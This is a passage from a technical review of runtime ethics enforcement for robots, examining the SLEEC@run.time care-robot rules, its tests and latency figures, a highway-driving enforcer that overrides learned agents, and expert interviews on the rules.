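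### The ethics state space

De Sanctis and colleagues also give a theoretical account of what enforcement achieves. They define an ethics state space, written Σ, which contains only those facts about the robot and its surroundings that bear on the ethical principles of the people involved. An ethical criterion θ divides it into three regions:

| Region | General meaning | Definition in terms of SLEEC rules |
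|---|---|---|
| ethics-respectful, θ(Σ) | the robot's behaviour satisfies the criterion | no rule has been triggered, assuming a complete ruleset |
| ethics-critical, θ_crit(Σ) | the behaviour may be unacceptable, but corrective actions exist | one or more conditions in the rules are true, and obligations follow |
| ethics-disregarding, θ_dis(Σ) | the behaviour is unacceptable and there is no way back | there are no rules, the ruleset is incomplete, or the robot fails to fulfil its obligations |

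A system is *ethics enforceable* if, for any change of state, fulfilling some set of obligations leads it back to the respectful region. The enforcer issues those obligations.

The word "critical" is misleading for many of these states. Rule S6 requires the robot to deliver a meal when a patient is ready to eat, so an ordinary lunch puts the system in the critical region although nobody has done anything wrong. The definition also seems to let a state fit both the respectful and the critical region. If a room is too warm but empty, for example, one condition is true but no obligation follows. It makes more sense to count a state as critical only if a rule's whole triggering condition is true.

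The assumption that the ruleset is complete matters much more. Suppose a patient falls in the corridor. None of the nine rules mentions falls, so no rule applies, and the Enforcer's inputs and outputs look the same as when all is well. An empty ruleset is the extreme case, since it never triggers anything. De Sanctis and colleagues recognise this danger and place both empty and incomplete rulesets in the disregarding region. The system may therefore be in that region when the patient falls, but the Enforcer cannot detect this. Only people can establish which region the robot is in, by judging whether the rules cover everything that matters.

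### Does an obligation lead back to the good region?

Even with a complete ruleset, fulfilling an obligation does not always bring the system back. Let T1 to Tk be the triggering conditions of all the rules, and let s′ be the state after the robot has done what they require. The system is in the respectful region only if all of these conditions are false:

```
¬T1(s′) ∧ ¬T2(s′) ∧ ... ∧ ¬Tk(s′)
```

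This works for rule S3, which governs requests for a patient's data. When an authorised doctor asks for the training data of a patient who has given consent, the triggering condition is true and the robot has to share the data. Once it has, the request is no longer open, and the rule stops applying as long as the Monitor sets the input for the request to false. If no other rule applies either, the system is back in the respectful region.

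Rule S1b is different. It has the robot alert the nurse and close the door if the patient refuses to leave it open in a warm room:

| | Permission asked | Room at 26 °C or more | Patient agrees | S1b applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the robot acts | yes | yes | no | yes |
| after the robot acts | yes | yes | no | yes |

Neither action changes any of the three conditions, and closing the door may even keep the room warm. The nurse might open a window, but that depends on the nurse. Under the definition, the system stays in the critical region even though the robot has done everything the rule requires.

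If another input changes, for example because the patient asks for a snack, the Enforcer runs the model again. S1b still applies, so the model again outputs the duty to alert the nurse. Unless other software filters out repeated obligations, the nurse may get a new alert every time an input changes.

Clauses that require no action have the same problem. Under rule S2a, the robot encourages a patient who complains of being tired, but does nothing if the patient prefers to exercise in silence. Doing nothing does not relieve the tiredness, so the triggering condition can stay true for the rest of the session even though the robot is behaving correctly.

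The definition could instead count a state as respectful if the robot has fulfilled, or still has time to fulfil, each obligation the rules impose. S1b and S2a would then cause no trouble, and a patient waiting for lunch would not count as an ethical problem until the meal was late. This would be a modest change, because De Sanctis and colleagues already use fulfilment to define part of the disregarding region. But the software would need to check whether the robot has completed its tasks, and the model would need to record the result.

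The definition of enforceability has another gap, because it requires that suitable obligations exist, but the Enforcer can issue only those in the rules. If the door is stuck, perhaps the robot should ask the nurse to close it, but `r_SLEEC` will still output the obligation to close the door. The grey-box rules in the older framework could include such a check in the condition ρ. The SLEEC encoding drops ρ, although rule authors could add an input such as "door can move" to their conditions. De Sanctis and colleagues define enforceability but do not prove that their care robot has this property.

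### What the Enforcer does not check

A wrong reading leads to a wrong obligation, as with the drone's person detector. Missing data are more worrying because most conditions in the published model are either true or false, with no value for "unknown". If the patient's smartwatch loses its connection, the Monitor has to keep the last value or choose one. An input for the risk of hypoglycaemia that stays false is then dangerous, because it looks the same as a real reading of no risk. The enforcer for the ventilator puts the machine into a safe mode if signals stop arriving, but the published design for SLEEC@run.time has no equivalent.

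Numerical thresholds add uncertainty even when the sensors work. The model treats a room as too warm at 26 °C or more, while a comment beside the code reads "above 26". This difference is trivial, but a thermometer error of half a degree matters more. If the temperature hovers around the limit, the condition can also switch on and off repeatedly, and each change starts another step. Developers often solve this with two thresholds. For example, a room could become "too warm" at 26 °C and stop being so only at 25 °C. The model would then have to store whether the room currently counts as too warm.

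The location of a threshold affects who can change it. The 26 °C limit is in the ASM, where a rule author can find it and change it by uploading a new version. The Monitor determines whether a patient has done too few repetitions, and it is outside the model that engineers analyse and simulate. Both thresholds affect how the robot treats people, so it would be better to keep both in the model.

Once the Enforcer has issued an obligation, success depends on the planner and the actuators. De Sanctis and colleagues assume that the robot has its own planner, which can work out how to perform the tasks. Their architecture has no explicit message that reports whether a task succeeded. The Monitor may detect the result if there is a suitable sensor and a condition that uses it. But if the robot sends an alert and the nurse's phone is off, the model's output is the same as if the nurse were already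 on the way.

De Sanctis and colleagues regard this separation as an advantage. They argue that the SLEEC rules are only an ethical layer, and that the robot underneath can use any planning method, including machine learning. Engineers can then change either the rules or the planner without rewriting the other. This is a strong argument for the design, because engineers can inspect and analyse nine rules kept outside the planner, but they can't do the same for a large learned planner.

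However, the separation does not make the planner reliable. A learned planner could misinterpret "wake the patient gently" even when the Enforcer has issued the correct obligation. An unset output also does not stop the planner from acting, so the planner could still wake a patient in REM sleep.

Black-box enforcement from the older framework could help here. A filter between the planner and the actuators could block any command that violates a current prohibition, however the planner produced it. The model would need to output prohibitions explicitly, and the filter would have to identify which commands would wake a patient. This is easy to judge for a command to speak loudly at the bedside, but harder for a command to drive past with a noisy trolley.

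## Experiments on correctness, delay and safety

De Sanctis and colleagues tested their enforcement software on 750 randomly generated situations and measured how quickly it responded. No patients took part, and no robot carried out the obligations. A study of simulated highway driving placed an Abstract State Machine (ASM) between a driving program and a car, and counted the crashes with and without the ASM.

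### Random tests of the care robot's rules

A generator created 750 test cases by giving random values to all the conditions in the nine rules for the care robot. For each case, it also listed the obligations that the rules require. A program called the Test runner then fed the values into the system in place of sensor readings. The enforcement software turned the values into tasks as it would for a real robot, but the Test runner also replaced the actuators, so it logged the tasks instead of carrying them out.

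The Test runner ran on a Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. The enforcement software ran on a workstation connected to the robot over a local WiFi network. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the Turtlebot over the humanoid robot partly to keep the robot's own perception from interfering with the simulated conditions.

In all 750 cases, the tasks matched the expected ones. If the software failed in a fraction p of such cases, the probability of 750 successes in a row would be:

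```
(1 − p)^750
```

This drops to 5% when p is about 0.004, so the failure rate is below roughly 0.4%, or one case in 250, with 95% confidence.

That bound applies only to situations drawn the same way. Random values produce some impossible patients, such as one who is awake and in REM sleep, and they produce rare emergencies about as often as routine events like lunch. In a rehabilitation centre the robot would repeatedly meet a few common situations, so its failure rate there could be higher or lower.

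Random testing can also leave the last clause of a long rule almost untested. In rule S2, the clause that suspends the session applies only if all four of the rule's conditions hold. If each condition is true half the time, all four hold in one case out of 16, or about 47 of the 750 cases. S2 also applies only during training, so if the generator chose evenly among four times of day (an assumption), the clause would come up in one case out of 64, or about 12 times.

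Twelve cases are enough to catch a simple mistake in that clause, such as a wrong condition or a swapped obligation. The ASM always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the mistake would have shown up every time. The probability that 750 random cases all missed the clause is less than one in 100,000. Twelve successes are weaker evidence against intermittent faults, such as a lost message, because they only put the clause's failure rate below about 22%, with 95% confidence.

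### Where the expected answers came from

De Sanctis and colleagues conclude that they formalized the rules correctly and that the software executes them correctly. The tests support the claim about execution well for the situations they covered. The claim about formalization depends on what "correctly" means, because the expected answers follow the same nested reading of "unless" as the ASM.

If the 750 cases included the patient who completes all ten repetitions and then reports a painful knee, the software gave the expected answer, which was to show the next exercise, and the case counted as a success. If the generator had used the last-true reading, the expected answer would have been an alert to the nurse, and the same output would have counted as a failure. The test therefore can't show which reading is right, or whether the rule is good for the patient.

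The expected and actual answers may overlap in another way. The software repository described in GSSI Robotics' *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems* includes utilities that convert ASM models to Python. If the test generator used such a conversion, any mistake in the AsmetaL file would have affected both sets of answers. To test the translation from English rules to AsmetaL, someone who has not seen the model would have to work out the expected answers from the English rules. Even 50 such cases would be useful, especially if a nurse wrote them.

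The test did not cover timing either. The Test runner never recorded a delay of more than 104 milliseconds before an obligation arrived, so it evidently did not wait out the one-minute rest in S2 or the five-minute deadline in S5. Each case also had only one set of conditions, so the test could not show what happens when a patient starts exercising again before the timer runs out.

De Sanctis and colleagues also take the result as evidence that the enforcer always brings the system back to the ethics-respectful region. The experiment could not establish this because the tasks given to the robot had no effect on the simulated patient or room, which left no later state to examine. For example, a test case for rule S1b would have counted as a success once the right tasks reached the Test runner, even though that rule can still apply after the robot has obeyed it.

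### How long an obligation takes

De Sanctis and colleagues measured three delays, each of which includes the one above it in this table:

| Part of the system | Average | Minimum | 99% of measurements below | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASMETA server, which executes the ASM | 1.68 ms | 1 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |
| Enforcer, including the server | 43.6 ms | 35 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| whole path, from new conditions to the obligation's arrival | 76.1 ms | 63 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |

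The ASM accounts for about 2% of the total delay. Most of the Enforcer's 43.6 ms is spent on its own Python code and its calls to the server, which runs in a separate container (an isolated environment on the same machine). The Monitor, the Executor, the message broker and the network take up the remaining time, roughly 32.5 ms. WiFi adds little, since a message took 3.4 ms on average to travel to the workstation and back. Improving the software around the model could therefore reduce the delay more than improving the model itself.

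The Enforcer's maximum is higher than the maximum for the whole path because it includes runs of the model that produce no obligation. Most changes in the conditions lead to such runs, which count towards the Enforcer's figures but not towards the total, because nothing reaches the robot. Most of the slow runs occurred at the start of an experiment, probably while the Java-based server was warming up. Because the averages in the table also cover different sets of events, the Enforcer's share of the total, which De Sanctis and colleagues put at 57%, is only approximate.

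A delay of 76 ms hardly matters for greeting a patient or reminding them to eat. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 11 centimetres in that time. But the figure excludes the slower parts of a real response. The camera has to count repetitions, a program has to decide that the patient has really stopped, and the robot has to reach a state where it can safely switch tasks. Together these could easily take several seconds.

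De Sanctis and colleagues call the Turtlebot a worst case because its computer is weak, but that computer ran only the Test runner. A workstation with a Xeon processor did the work they timed. A harder test would run the Enforcer and the ASMETA server on the robot's own computer, or use a crowded hospital network.

They also ran 250 cases on a 2020 MacBook Pro, with all components on the laptop, and report an average delay of 0.113 ms. This cannot be the same quantity as the 76.1 ms in the main experiment, because the laptop would then be more than 600 times faster than the workstation and about 15 times faster than the ASMETA server alone, whose quickest recorded step took 1 ms. The most likely explanation is a mistaken unit, since 0.113 seconds (113 ms) would be plausible for an older laptop running everything itself. Until someone checks the raw data, the laptop figure should not count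 as evidence of speed.

### Larger rulesets

The nine rules have 23 clauses, counting each default rule and each hedge clause. To see what happens with more clauses, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial models with 10 to 60 rules and 2 to 20 clauses per rule. The largest had 1,200 clauses. They ran 50 random cases on each model, 5,500 in all.

The server's time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. If n is the total number of clauses and T the time for a step, the best fit of a power law was:

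```
T ∝ n^2.07
```

The server's time grows as the number of clauses to the power 2.07, so doubling the clauses multiplies the time by about 4.2. This power law fits well (R² = 0.978, where 1 would be perfect), and better than a straight line or an exponential curve. The other components slowed down far less. With 1,200 clauses, the Enforcer without the server took 153 ms on average.

With up to about 100 clauses, the server is faster than the rest of the system. At around 300 clauses, it takes roughly 300 ms. Extrapolating with the exponent gives about five seconds for 1,200 clauses, which would be an awkward delay in a conversation and too long for the result to be useful in an emergency.

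Real rulesets are much smaller. Autocar, the largest one that De Sanctis and colleagues used for comparison, has 39 rules and about 58 clauses. The server took about 15 ms with an artificial model of 40 rules and 80 clauses. For the care robot, they used a model with 10 rules and 20 clauses, which took about 3 ms. That is longer than the 1.68 ms measured with the actual rules, probably because slow first steps raise an average over 50 cases more than an average over 750.

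De Sanctis and colleagues attribute the quadratic growth to the complexity of executing the model. Their results suggest that the cause is more likely something that depends on the size of the whole model than the nesting of guards. The guard of a late clause repeats all the earlier conditions, so if nesting were the cause, 15 rules with 20 clauses each should take much longer than 60 rules with five clauses each. Models of these two shapes, both with about 300 clauses, took similar times. The server might, for example, search a list of all n inputs each time it looks one up, in which case n lookups would take time proportional to n². This is a guess, but if it is right, a better data structure could remove most of the problem without changing the rules.

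A hospital could also avoid the problem by loading only the rules for the current setting. The rules for mealtimes don't need to be in the model during training, but someone would then have to make sure the software switches models in time.

### Earlier tests on medical devices

In 2023, Bonfanti and colleagues evaluated the framework that SLEEC@run.time builds on. They ran its enforcer with a simulated pillbox and with the control code of a real ventilator. They could not use the ventilator itself, so they ran its code on one computer and the enforcer on another.

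The safety experiments used deliberately unsafe situations. In one, someone had programmed the pillbox for 5:00 when the doctor had prescribed 6:00, and the enforcer stopped the pillbox before the first dose. In another, a patient on the ventilator failed to start a new breath in time, and the enforcer switched the machine to controlled breathing. In the next recorded state, the valve that lets air in was open and the patient was inhaling.

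The last line of the log records the state after the intervention, which the 750 test cases do not. A reader can therefore see that the action had the intended effect, at least in the simulation. But Bonfanti and colleagues present only a handful of such traces, which show that the enforcer can work but not how often it fails.

They also timed five scenarios. These are the figures for the cycles in which the enforcer used the largest share of the time, about 90% or more:

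| Scenario | Whole cycle | Enforcer | ASM alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| reschedule a missed pill | 118 ms | 109 ms | 27 ms |
| skip a missed pill | 148 ms | 134 ms | 36 ms |
| skip the next pill after a late one | 124 ms | 111 ms | 30 ms |
| take over a patient's breathing | 140 ms | 126 ms | 32 ms |
| return control to a patient who breathes again | 202 ms | 187 ms | 51 ms |

Bonfanti and colleagues attribute the high share mainly to the execution of the ASM, because the simulator was built for checking models and not for speed. But the ASM took only about a quarter of the enforcer's time in each of these cycles. Most of the delay came from the surrounding software, as in the 2026 experiment.

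Bonfanti and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for the pillbox, which can wait while the enforcer decides because a few seconds make no difference. They think the ventilator needs a faster version, since it has to keep running and a slow decision may come after the harm. This seems less serious for a missed breath, because the ventilator already waits between 10 and 60 seconds before it treats a pause as dangerous, and another 0.13 seconds adds little. For faster dangers, Bonfanti and colleagues recommend a different method.

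### A driving program and its enforcer

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues ran a larger experiment in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, testing whether an ASM could keep a badly driven car from crashing. They used a shared case study from the ABZ 2025 conference, which covers ASMs and related formal methods. Patrizia Scandurra belongs to both this group and the one behind SLEEC@run.time.

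The case study supplies driving programs, or agents, trained by deep Q-learning. In this method, a neural network learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run. There are two kinds of agent:

- The base agent learned from penalties for collisions and rewards for driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane.
- The adversarial agent learned from rewards for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes. It tries to crash.

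The agent chooses once or twice per simulated second whether to speed up, slow down, carry on or, on a road with several lanes, change lane. The enforcer receives the agent's observations and choice, and can replace that choice before it reaches the car. This is black-box enforcement because the enforcer cannot look inside the agent.

The main rule concerns the distance to the car in front. It uses a formula from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model of safe driving:

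```
d = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max)² / (2·β_min) − v_f² / (2·β_max)
```

If the result is negative, d is zero. The speed of the rear car, which the agent drives, is v_r, the speed of the car in front is v_f, and ρ is the response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers if it accelerates as hard as it can (a_max) until it responds. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop when braking at β_min. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while braking as hard as it can (β_max).

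Suppose, for illustration, that both cars travel at 20 metres per second and all three rates are 5 metres per second squared. With a response time of one second, the safe distance is 20 + 2.5 + 62.5 − 40 = 45 metres. With half a second, it is about 21 metres, so an agent that decides more often can drive much closer to the car in front.

Bombarda and colleagues wrote four ASMs:

- **Super safe** brakes whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance for the worst case, in which the rear car is at top speed and the front car is standing still.
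- **Safe** brakes whenever the gap is smaller than d at the current speeds.
- **Fast** adds a rule that speeds the car up when the gap is well above d, for example 70% greater.
- **Keep right** adds a rule for a three-lane road, which moves the car one lane to the right if that lane is free.

These rules all write to a single location, `outAction`, so two firing at once could easily cause an inconsistent update. Bombarda and colleagues prevented this by making the guards mutually exclusive. On the three-lane road, moving right takes priority over braking, even if the car in front is too close. A lane counts as free if the car would detect no vehicle ahead after changing into it. The rule does not check for a car coming up from behind in that lane, so it would be too weak for a real road.

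Before the simulation, Bombarda and colleagues used the model checker nuXmv to prove that the rules select the right action. One formula states that if the gap is at most d, the next action is to slow down. The checker could not prove these properties in their original temporal-logic form, but it succeeded once they rewrote them as invariants. The proof covers the enforcer's decisions but not the movement of the cars, so they used the simulation to check for collisions.

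### Crashes with and without the enforcer

Bombarda and colleagues tested each agent with and without enforcement, at one and at two decisions per second. They ran each of the 24 combinations 50 times, and each run ended when the car crashed or after 100 simulated seconds. The table's crash figures combine both decision rates, while the other two columns are averages for one decision per second.

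| Road and agent | ASM | Crashes in 100 runs | Distance driven | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one lane, base | none | 0 | 0.97 km | |
| | super safe | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| | safe | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| | fast | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |
| one lane, adversarial | none | 100 | 0.08 km | |
| | super safe | 0 | 1.34 km | 63% |
| | safe | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| | fast | 0 | 1.47 km | 51% |
| three lanes, base | none | 10 | 1.97 km | |
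| | keep right | 0 | 2.01 km | 49% |
| three lanes, adversarial | none | 100 | 0.35 km | |
| | keep right | 1 | 1.97 km | 50% |

Overall, the car crashed in 210 of 400 runs without an enforcer and in 1 of 800 runs with an enforcer. However, 200 of the 210 crashes came from the agent that was trained to crash. Those runs show that a few simple rules can control even such an agent, but not how much an ordinary driving program would benefit.

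The more relevant comparison is for the base agent on three lanes, which crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the enforcer and in none of 100 with it. If enforcement made no difference, the chance of all ten crashes falling in the unenforced runs would be less than one in a thousand, so the benefit is probably real. A hundred runs without a crash are still consistent with a crash rate of up to about 3%. On a single lane, the base agent never crashed even without the enforcer, so the enforcer could only change how far it drove.

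With the super safe rule, the base agent covered 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with 970 metres on its own. The car did not crash, but it almost stopped. The rule is only partly responsible, because the adversarial agent drove 1.34 km under the same rule. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the enforcer does nothing when no car is visible ahead, and that the base agent then slows down until it stops. The super safe rule brakes so early that the car in front soon drives out of sight, which triggers this weakness in the base agent. Testing the rule or the agent alone would not have revealed this interaction.

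The rule for keeping right also had an unexpected effect. It was meant to encourage driving on the right, but the base agent drove less in the right-hand lane under enforcement, even though every individual decision could be correct according to the rule. At one decision per second, the agent drove 1.79 of its 1.97 km in that lane without the enforcer and 1.34 of 2.01 km with it. The results vary a lot between runs, but the average also fell at two decisions per second. Bombarda and colleagues explain that the agent had learned to stay on the right, whereas the enforcer changes lane only if the lane is completely free. Only the adversarial agent, which had no such habit, spent more time on the right under enforcement.

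The one crash under enforcement happened on three lanes, with the adversarial agent and one decision per second. The enforcer applied its rules correctly, but its data was incomplete. The car can observe only the four closest vehicles ahead, so if these are all in other lanes, it may not detect a car directly in front, and the enforcer stays inactive. In this run, the car in front came into view only during an overtaking manoeuvre, too late for a system that responds once per second.

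Bombarda and colleagues believe that making two decisions per second solves this problem. They saw no crashes in the 50 runs at that rate, or in 50 more. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because one crash in 50 runs suggests a crash rate of about 2%, and with a 2% crash rate, 100 runs would pass without a crash about 13% of the time. Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures may still occur.

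The enforcer added at most 6.07 seconds, on average, to a run with about 200 decisions, or about 30 ms per decision. A car at 30 metres per second travels less than a metre in 30 ms. The delay could hardly have mattered in the experiment, because the computer needed no more than about 23 real seconds, on average, to simulate 100 seconds. The simulation did not run in step with a real clock, which a car would have to do.

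### Measuring what happens to patients

The highway study compares the same agent with and without enforcement and measures what happens to the car. The care robot experiment never runs the robot without SLEEC rules and doesn't measure outcomes, so it can't show whether the rules improve anything for patients.

An experiment of this kind seems feasible. Researchers could simulate a day in the rehabilitation centre, with patients who tire, fall asleep, refuse food and sometimes ignore the robot. They could run the robot without the rules, with the nested reading of "unless" and with the last-true reading, and then compare figures such as these:

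| What to count | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|
| minutes until a nurse sees a patient at risk of hypoglycaemia | under S5, the robot only reminds an awake patient to eat |
| alerts per nurse per shift | under S1b, the robot may alert the nurse again each time an input changes |
| training sessions that never start | under S1 as printed, the robot never asks about the door |
| minutes a door stays open against a patient's wishes | the door is stuck, or the planner ignores the obligation |

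In the first three rows, the software could pass every comparison of obligations and still perform badly. Counting alerts also guards against a result like that of the super safe car. A robot that calls a nurse at every opportunity would reach at-risk patients quickly, but the staff would soon stop responding.

The simulated patients would be the weak point, because they are harder to model than cars on a simulated highway, which follow fairly simple rules. Nobody knows exactly how a tired patient reacts when a robot encourages them for the third time. The results would depend on assumptions about such reactions, so the researchers would have to vary these assumptions and check the most important ones with real patients.

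For rules without an obvious outcome, one can at least check the robot's behaviour instead of its instructions. Sun took this approach to traffic law with *REDriver*, an enforcer that does not use an ASM. It monitors the route that a self-driving system plans and repairs the route if a violation is likely. Sun tested it with two versions of Apollo, a widely used driving system, in situations where Apollo breaks Chinese traffic laws, and reports that Apollo obeyed the laws significantly better with REDriver. For the care robot, a similar program could check the recorded behaviour against the rules, including the time limits. It would detect if the robot announced an alert that never reached a nurse, or if it woke a patient after six minutes instead of five.

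It is harder to agree on what counts as a good result in care than in driving. Everyone wants fewer crashes, but the rule about encouraging patients has to balance their progress in training against their wish to be left alone. An experiment could measure both, for instance by recording completed exercises and the share of patients who felt pressured. Patients and staff would still have to decide how many extra exercises justify one more patient feeling pressured.

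## Expert interviews and the trial on a humanoid robot

De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academics whether the nine rules for the care robot were right, and ran one of the rules on a humanoid robot called ARI. Both studies were small. The team wrote the rules using a method that Townsend and colleagues published in 2022, and the interviews were the last step.

### How people write the rules

Townsend and colleagues demonstrate their method on a robot that helps people dress at home. The robot has cameras, speech recognition and a touch screen, it can open and close the curtains, and the user wears a watch that detects falls. The method has five stages:

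1. The team lists the principles that matter in this setting. It starts from seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, which include justice and avoiding harm, and adds principles from laws, professional codes and the customs of the people concerned. For dressing, the list includes autonomy and privacy.
2. The team maps these principles to the robot's capabilities. Autonomy is too abstract to program, so the team chooses a proxy for it, such as the user's assent, which the robot can obtain through speech recognition. It then writes default rules. One of them is that when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
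3. The team looks for concerns, meaning ways in which a default rule could violate a norm. Open curtains could expose someone who is getting dressed.
4. The team identifies conflicts between principles and decides which principle matters more in this situation. Here it puts privacy above autonomy and adds a hedge clause. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
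5. The team labels the rule as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural, notes which principles it helps or harms, and examines the longer rule again. A refusal may upset the user, so the team adds a second hedge clause. If the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

After each new clause, the rule goes back to stage 3. The team stops when further work would no longer increase its confidence in the rule.

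The resulting rules depend a lot on who is consulted. Another rule in the same example has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user, unless the user is on the third floor or above. That exception stops working if someone builds a block of flats across the street, and a person who lives there is more likely to think of this than an engineer. Townsend and colleagues want the team to consult users, carers, lawyers, ethicists, advocacy groups and community leaders, among others. They think this makes the rules more legitimate.

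De Sanctis and colleagues drafted and revised the care robot's rules themselves before taking them to outside experts. They seem to have skipped part of stage 2, because rules S1 and S1b require the robot to close a door, which is not among the five main capabilities they list for it. Either the list is incomplete or the rules require something the robot cannot do.

### The four interviews

Two members of the team interviewed each expert separately for 60 to 90 minutes. For every rule, they asked whether it was correct and effective, whether the notes named the right principles, and whether it had the right labels. At the end, they asked whether any rules were missing.

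All four experts worked in computing and had published on SLEEC rules. According to GSSI Robotics, the first was an assistant professor who worked on logic-based AI and formal philosophy, and the second was a doctoral student who tested ethics-aware systems. The third specialised in formal verification, and the fourth in privacy technology and human-centred design. The team chose them partly because they were available and had worked with it before.

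The experts found the rules generally clear and correct. They also suggested changes, which the team adopted once all six authors agreed:

| Rule | Change | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| S1, start of training | The last hedge clause had dealt with physical discomfort. In the new version, the robot asks about the door if the room is too warm. | experts 1 and 3 |
| S1a and S1b | These new rules cover patients who agree or refuse to leave the door open. | expert 3, with adjustments by expert 4 |
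| S2a | This new rule covers patients who complain of being tired while exercising. | expert 1, with refinements by expert 3 |
| S3, requests for data | The clause about consent no longer counts as serving autonomy. | expert 1 |
| S3, requests for data | The notes now specify whether a principle concerns the patient or the person asking. | expert 3 |

The experts disagreed about the consent clause in S3, which forbids the robot from sharing a patient's data if the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. The team had originally noted that this clause serves autonomy, and experts 2 and 4 agreed. Expert 1 argued that it merely reflects a legal requirement. The team sided with expert 1 and changed the clause, but the paper does not explain why.

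The two views are compatible, because "legal" describes where a norm comes from and autonomy is a value that the norm may protect. A law that requires consent, for example, can protect autonomy, and Townsend and colleagues use consent as their standard proxy for it. The final notes are also inconsistent. They describe S1a as respecting autonomy when the patient consents to an open door, but they don't describe S3 that way when the patient withholds consent to sharing data.

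The notes don't affect the robot's behavior, because they are not part of the Abstract State Machine. They could matter when someone revises the rules. Suppose a new law lets hospitals share training data without the patient's consent. An engineer may then delete the consent clause if it is there only because of the old law, but there is still a reason to keep it if it also protects the patient's autonomy.

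### What the experts could not tell

The team revised the rules between interviews, so each expert reviewed a different draft. This is a good way to improve the rules, but it makes the experts' approval harder to interpret. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the last expert suggested only minor adjustments. The rules may have been nearly right by then, or this expert may have been less critical than the others. If all four had reviewed the final version, the team could have told which was true.

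The order of the interviews may also explain why a mistake remained in S1, whose last clause, read literally, prevents the robot from ever asking about the door. The third expert suggested splitting the rule, so probably only the fourth saw anything close to the final wording, even though all four would have been well qualified to spot the mistake.

"Unless" raises a similar problem. The experts judged rules written in English, and the paper does not report which of the two readings they had in mind. An expert who took the last true clause to be decisive would have approved a version of S5 that the software does not run, in which the robot alerts a nurse whenever a patient who isn't ready to eat is at risk of hypoglycaemia. The anonymised transcripts are public, so someone could check whether the question came up.

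The main weakness is that the team interviewed no patients, nurses, lawyers or ethicists. A diabetes nurse would probably have objected to rule S2a, which came out of the interviews. It requires the robot to encourage a patient who complains of being tired, unless the patient prefers to exercise in silence. But these patients have diabetes, so tiredness can be a symptom of low blood sugar, and exercise can lower blood sugar further. None of the five rules for training mentions glucose. The robot's other software may detect the danger, but S2a would still require the robot to encourage the patient.

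The four experts could only guess what counts as consent under S3, whether a patient can withdraw it, and whether patients want a robot to encourage them at all. A lawyer might have raised the first two questions, and patients could have answered the third.

The experts' independence was also limited. They had all published on SLEEC rules and worked with the team, so they were unlikely to question whether a list of rules was the right approach. They were well placed to improve the rules' wording and structure, and most of the changes in the table are of this kind. The interviews are therefore reasonable evidence that specialists find the rules understandable, but weak evidence that the rules are right for patients.

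### Studies with lawyers, ethicists and users

Other groups involved a wider range of people. Getir Yaman and colleagues had lawyers and ethicists help identify the rules for their firefighting drone and dressing robot.

Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer centre in Barcelona helped define the tasks of the home-care robot that Calinescu and colleagues discuss. They settled on helping someone cook a simple pasta dish and calling for help after a fall or in a fire. Their input was valuable, but it concerned the robot's tasks and not necessarily the wording of its rules. The first version of the rules still delayed help for an unconscious person.

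So involving more kinds of people does not guarantee good rules, and none of these studies measured how much it helps. Researchers could find out by asking two groups to write rules for the same scenario, one made up of software specialists and one that also includes nurses, patients and a lawyer. A third group could then judge how each ruleset handles realistic cases, without knowing who wrote which.

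Calinescu and colleagues say a project should end if the people involved cannot agree on the rules or if the robot cannot do what the rules require. They regard this as a success, because it prevents the deployment of a robot that would violate people's norms. The process for the care robot does not mention this possible outcome.

### The trial on ARI

ARI is a humanoid robot made by PAL Robotics. De Sanctis and colleagues combined some of its built-in functions into what they call presentation modules, each of which carries out one obligation, such as greeting the patient or showing an exercise. Other programs can start these modules by sending messages over ROS, and in the trial the Executor sent them.

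The researchers tested only rule S2, which covers patients who pause during training. They report that the robot carried out the correct obligation in each situation, and they have published a video. Pictures from GSSI Robotics show the robot displaying jumping jacks and push-ups, reacting to a choice on its screen, and suspending the session. These actions correspond to three of the rule's four clauses. The remaining clause requires spoken encouragement, which would be hard to show in a still picture.

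The prototype does not implement time limits, although S2 requires a one-minute rest before the next exercise. One picture shows ARI displaying a countdown, but this doesn't mean that the robot was following the delay in the Abstract State Machine. De Sanctis and colleagues plan to add time limits in future work, using ROS's waiting and timeout functions.

The trial shows that the enforcement software can control a commercial humanoid through the robot's existing interfaces. It adds to the 750 test cases, in which the software only logged the robot's tasks. This result is useful for a new method because a design that seems sound can still fail when engineers try to connect it to a real machine.

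The result is also modest. The paper does not mention any patients, report how often the team repeated the trial, or list any failures. It does not explain whether ARI's camera counted the repetitions or whether someone entered the conditions by hand. The paper does not describe a case in which ARI was busy with another task when an obligation arose, so the trial provides little evidence of how the robot handles interruptions.

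S2 was also a convenient choice because ARI can fulfil it with speech, its screen and a message to a nurse. Closing a door or delivering a meal would be harder, because the robot would have to move safely around people and check whether it had succeeded. The paper concludes from its experiments, including the one on ARI, that the enforcement software "ensures compliance with ethical principles". The trial supports only the narrower claim that one rule can produce the intended behaviour on a real robot.

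### Situations that no rule covers

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that any list of rules will miss something. They quote Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that no set of rules can cover every conceivable situation. They also cite the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could formulate a rule with all its exceptions built in. Such a rule would be too long for anyone to learn or use.

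This creates a problem for the theory behind SLEEC@run.time, which assumes a complete ruleset when it defines the ethics-respectful region. If Turing was right, the assumption is never true, and no real robot is guaranteed to be in that region. The theory needs a weaker condition, such as a ruleset that is complete enough for its setting. But Calinescu and colleagues list when a ruleset is "sufficient" as an open problem in the field.

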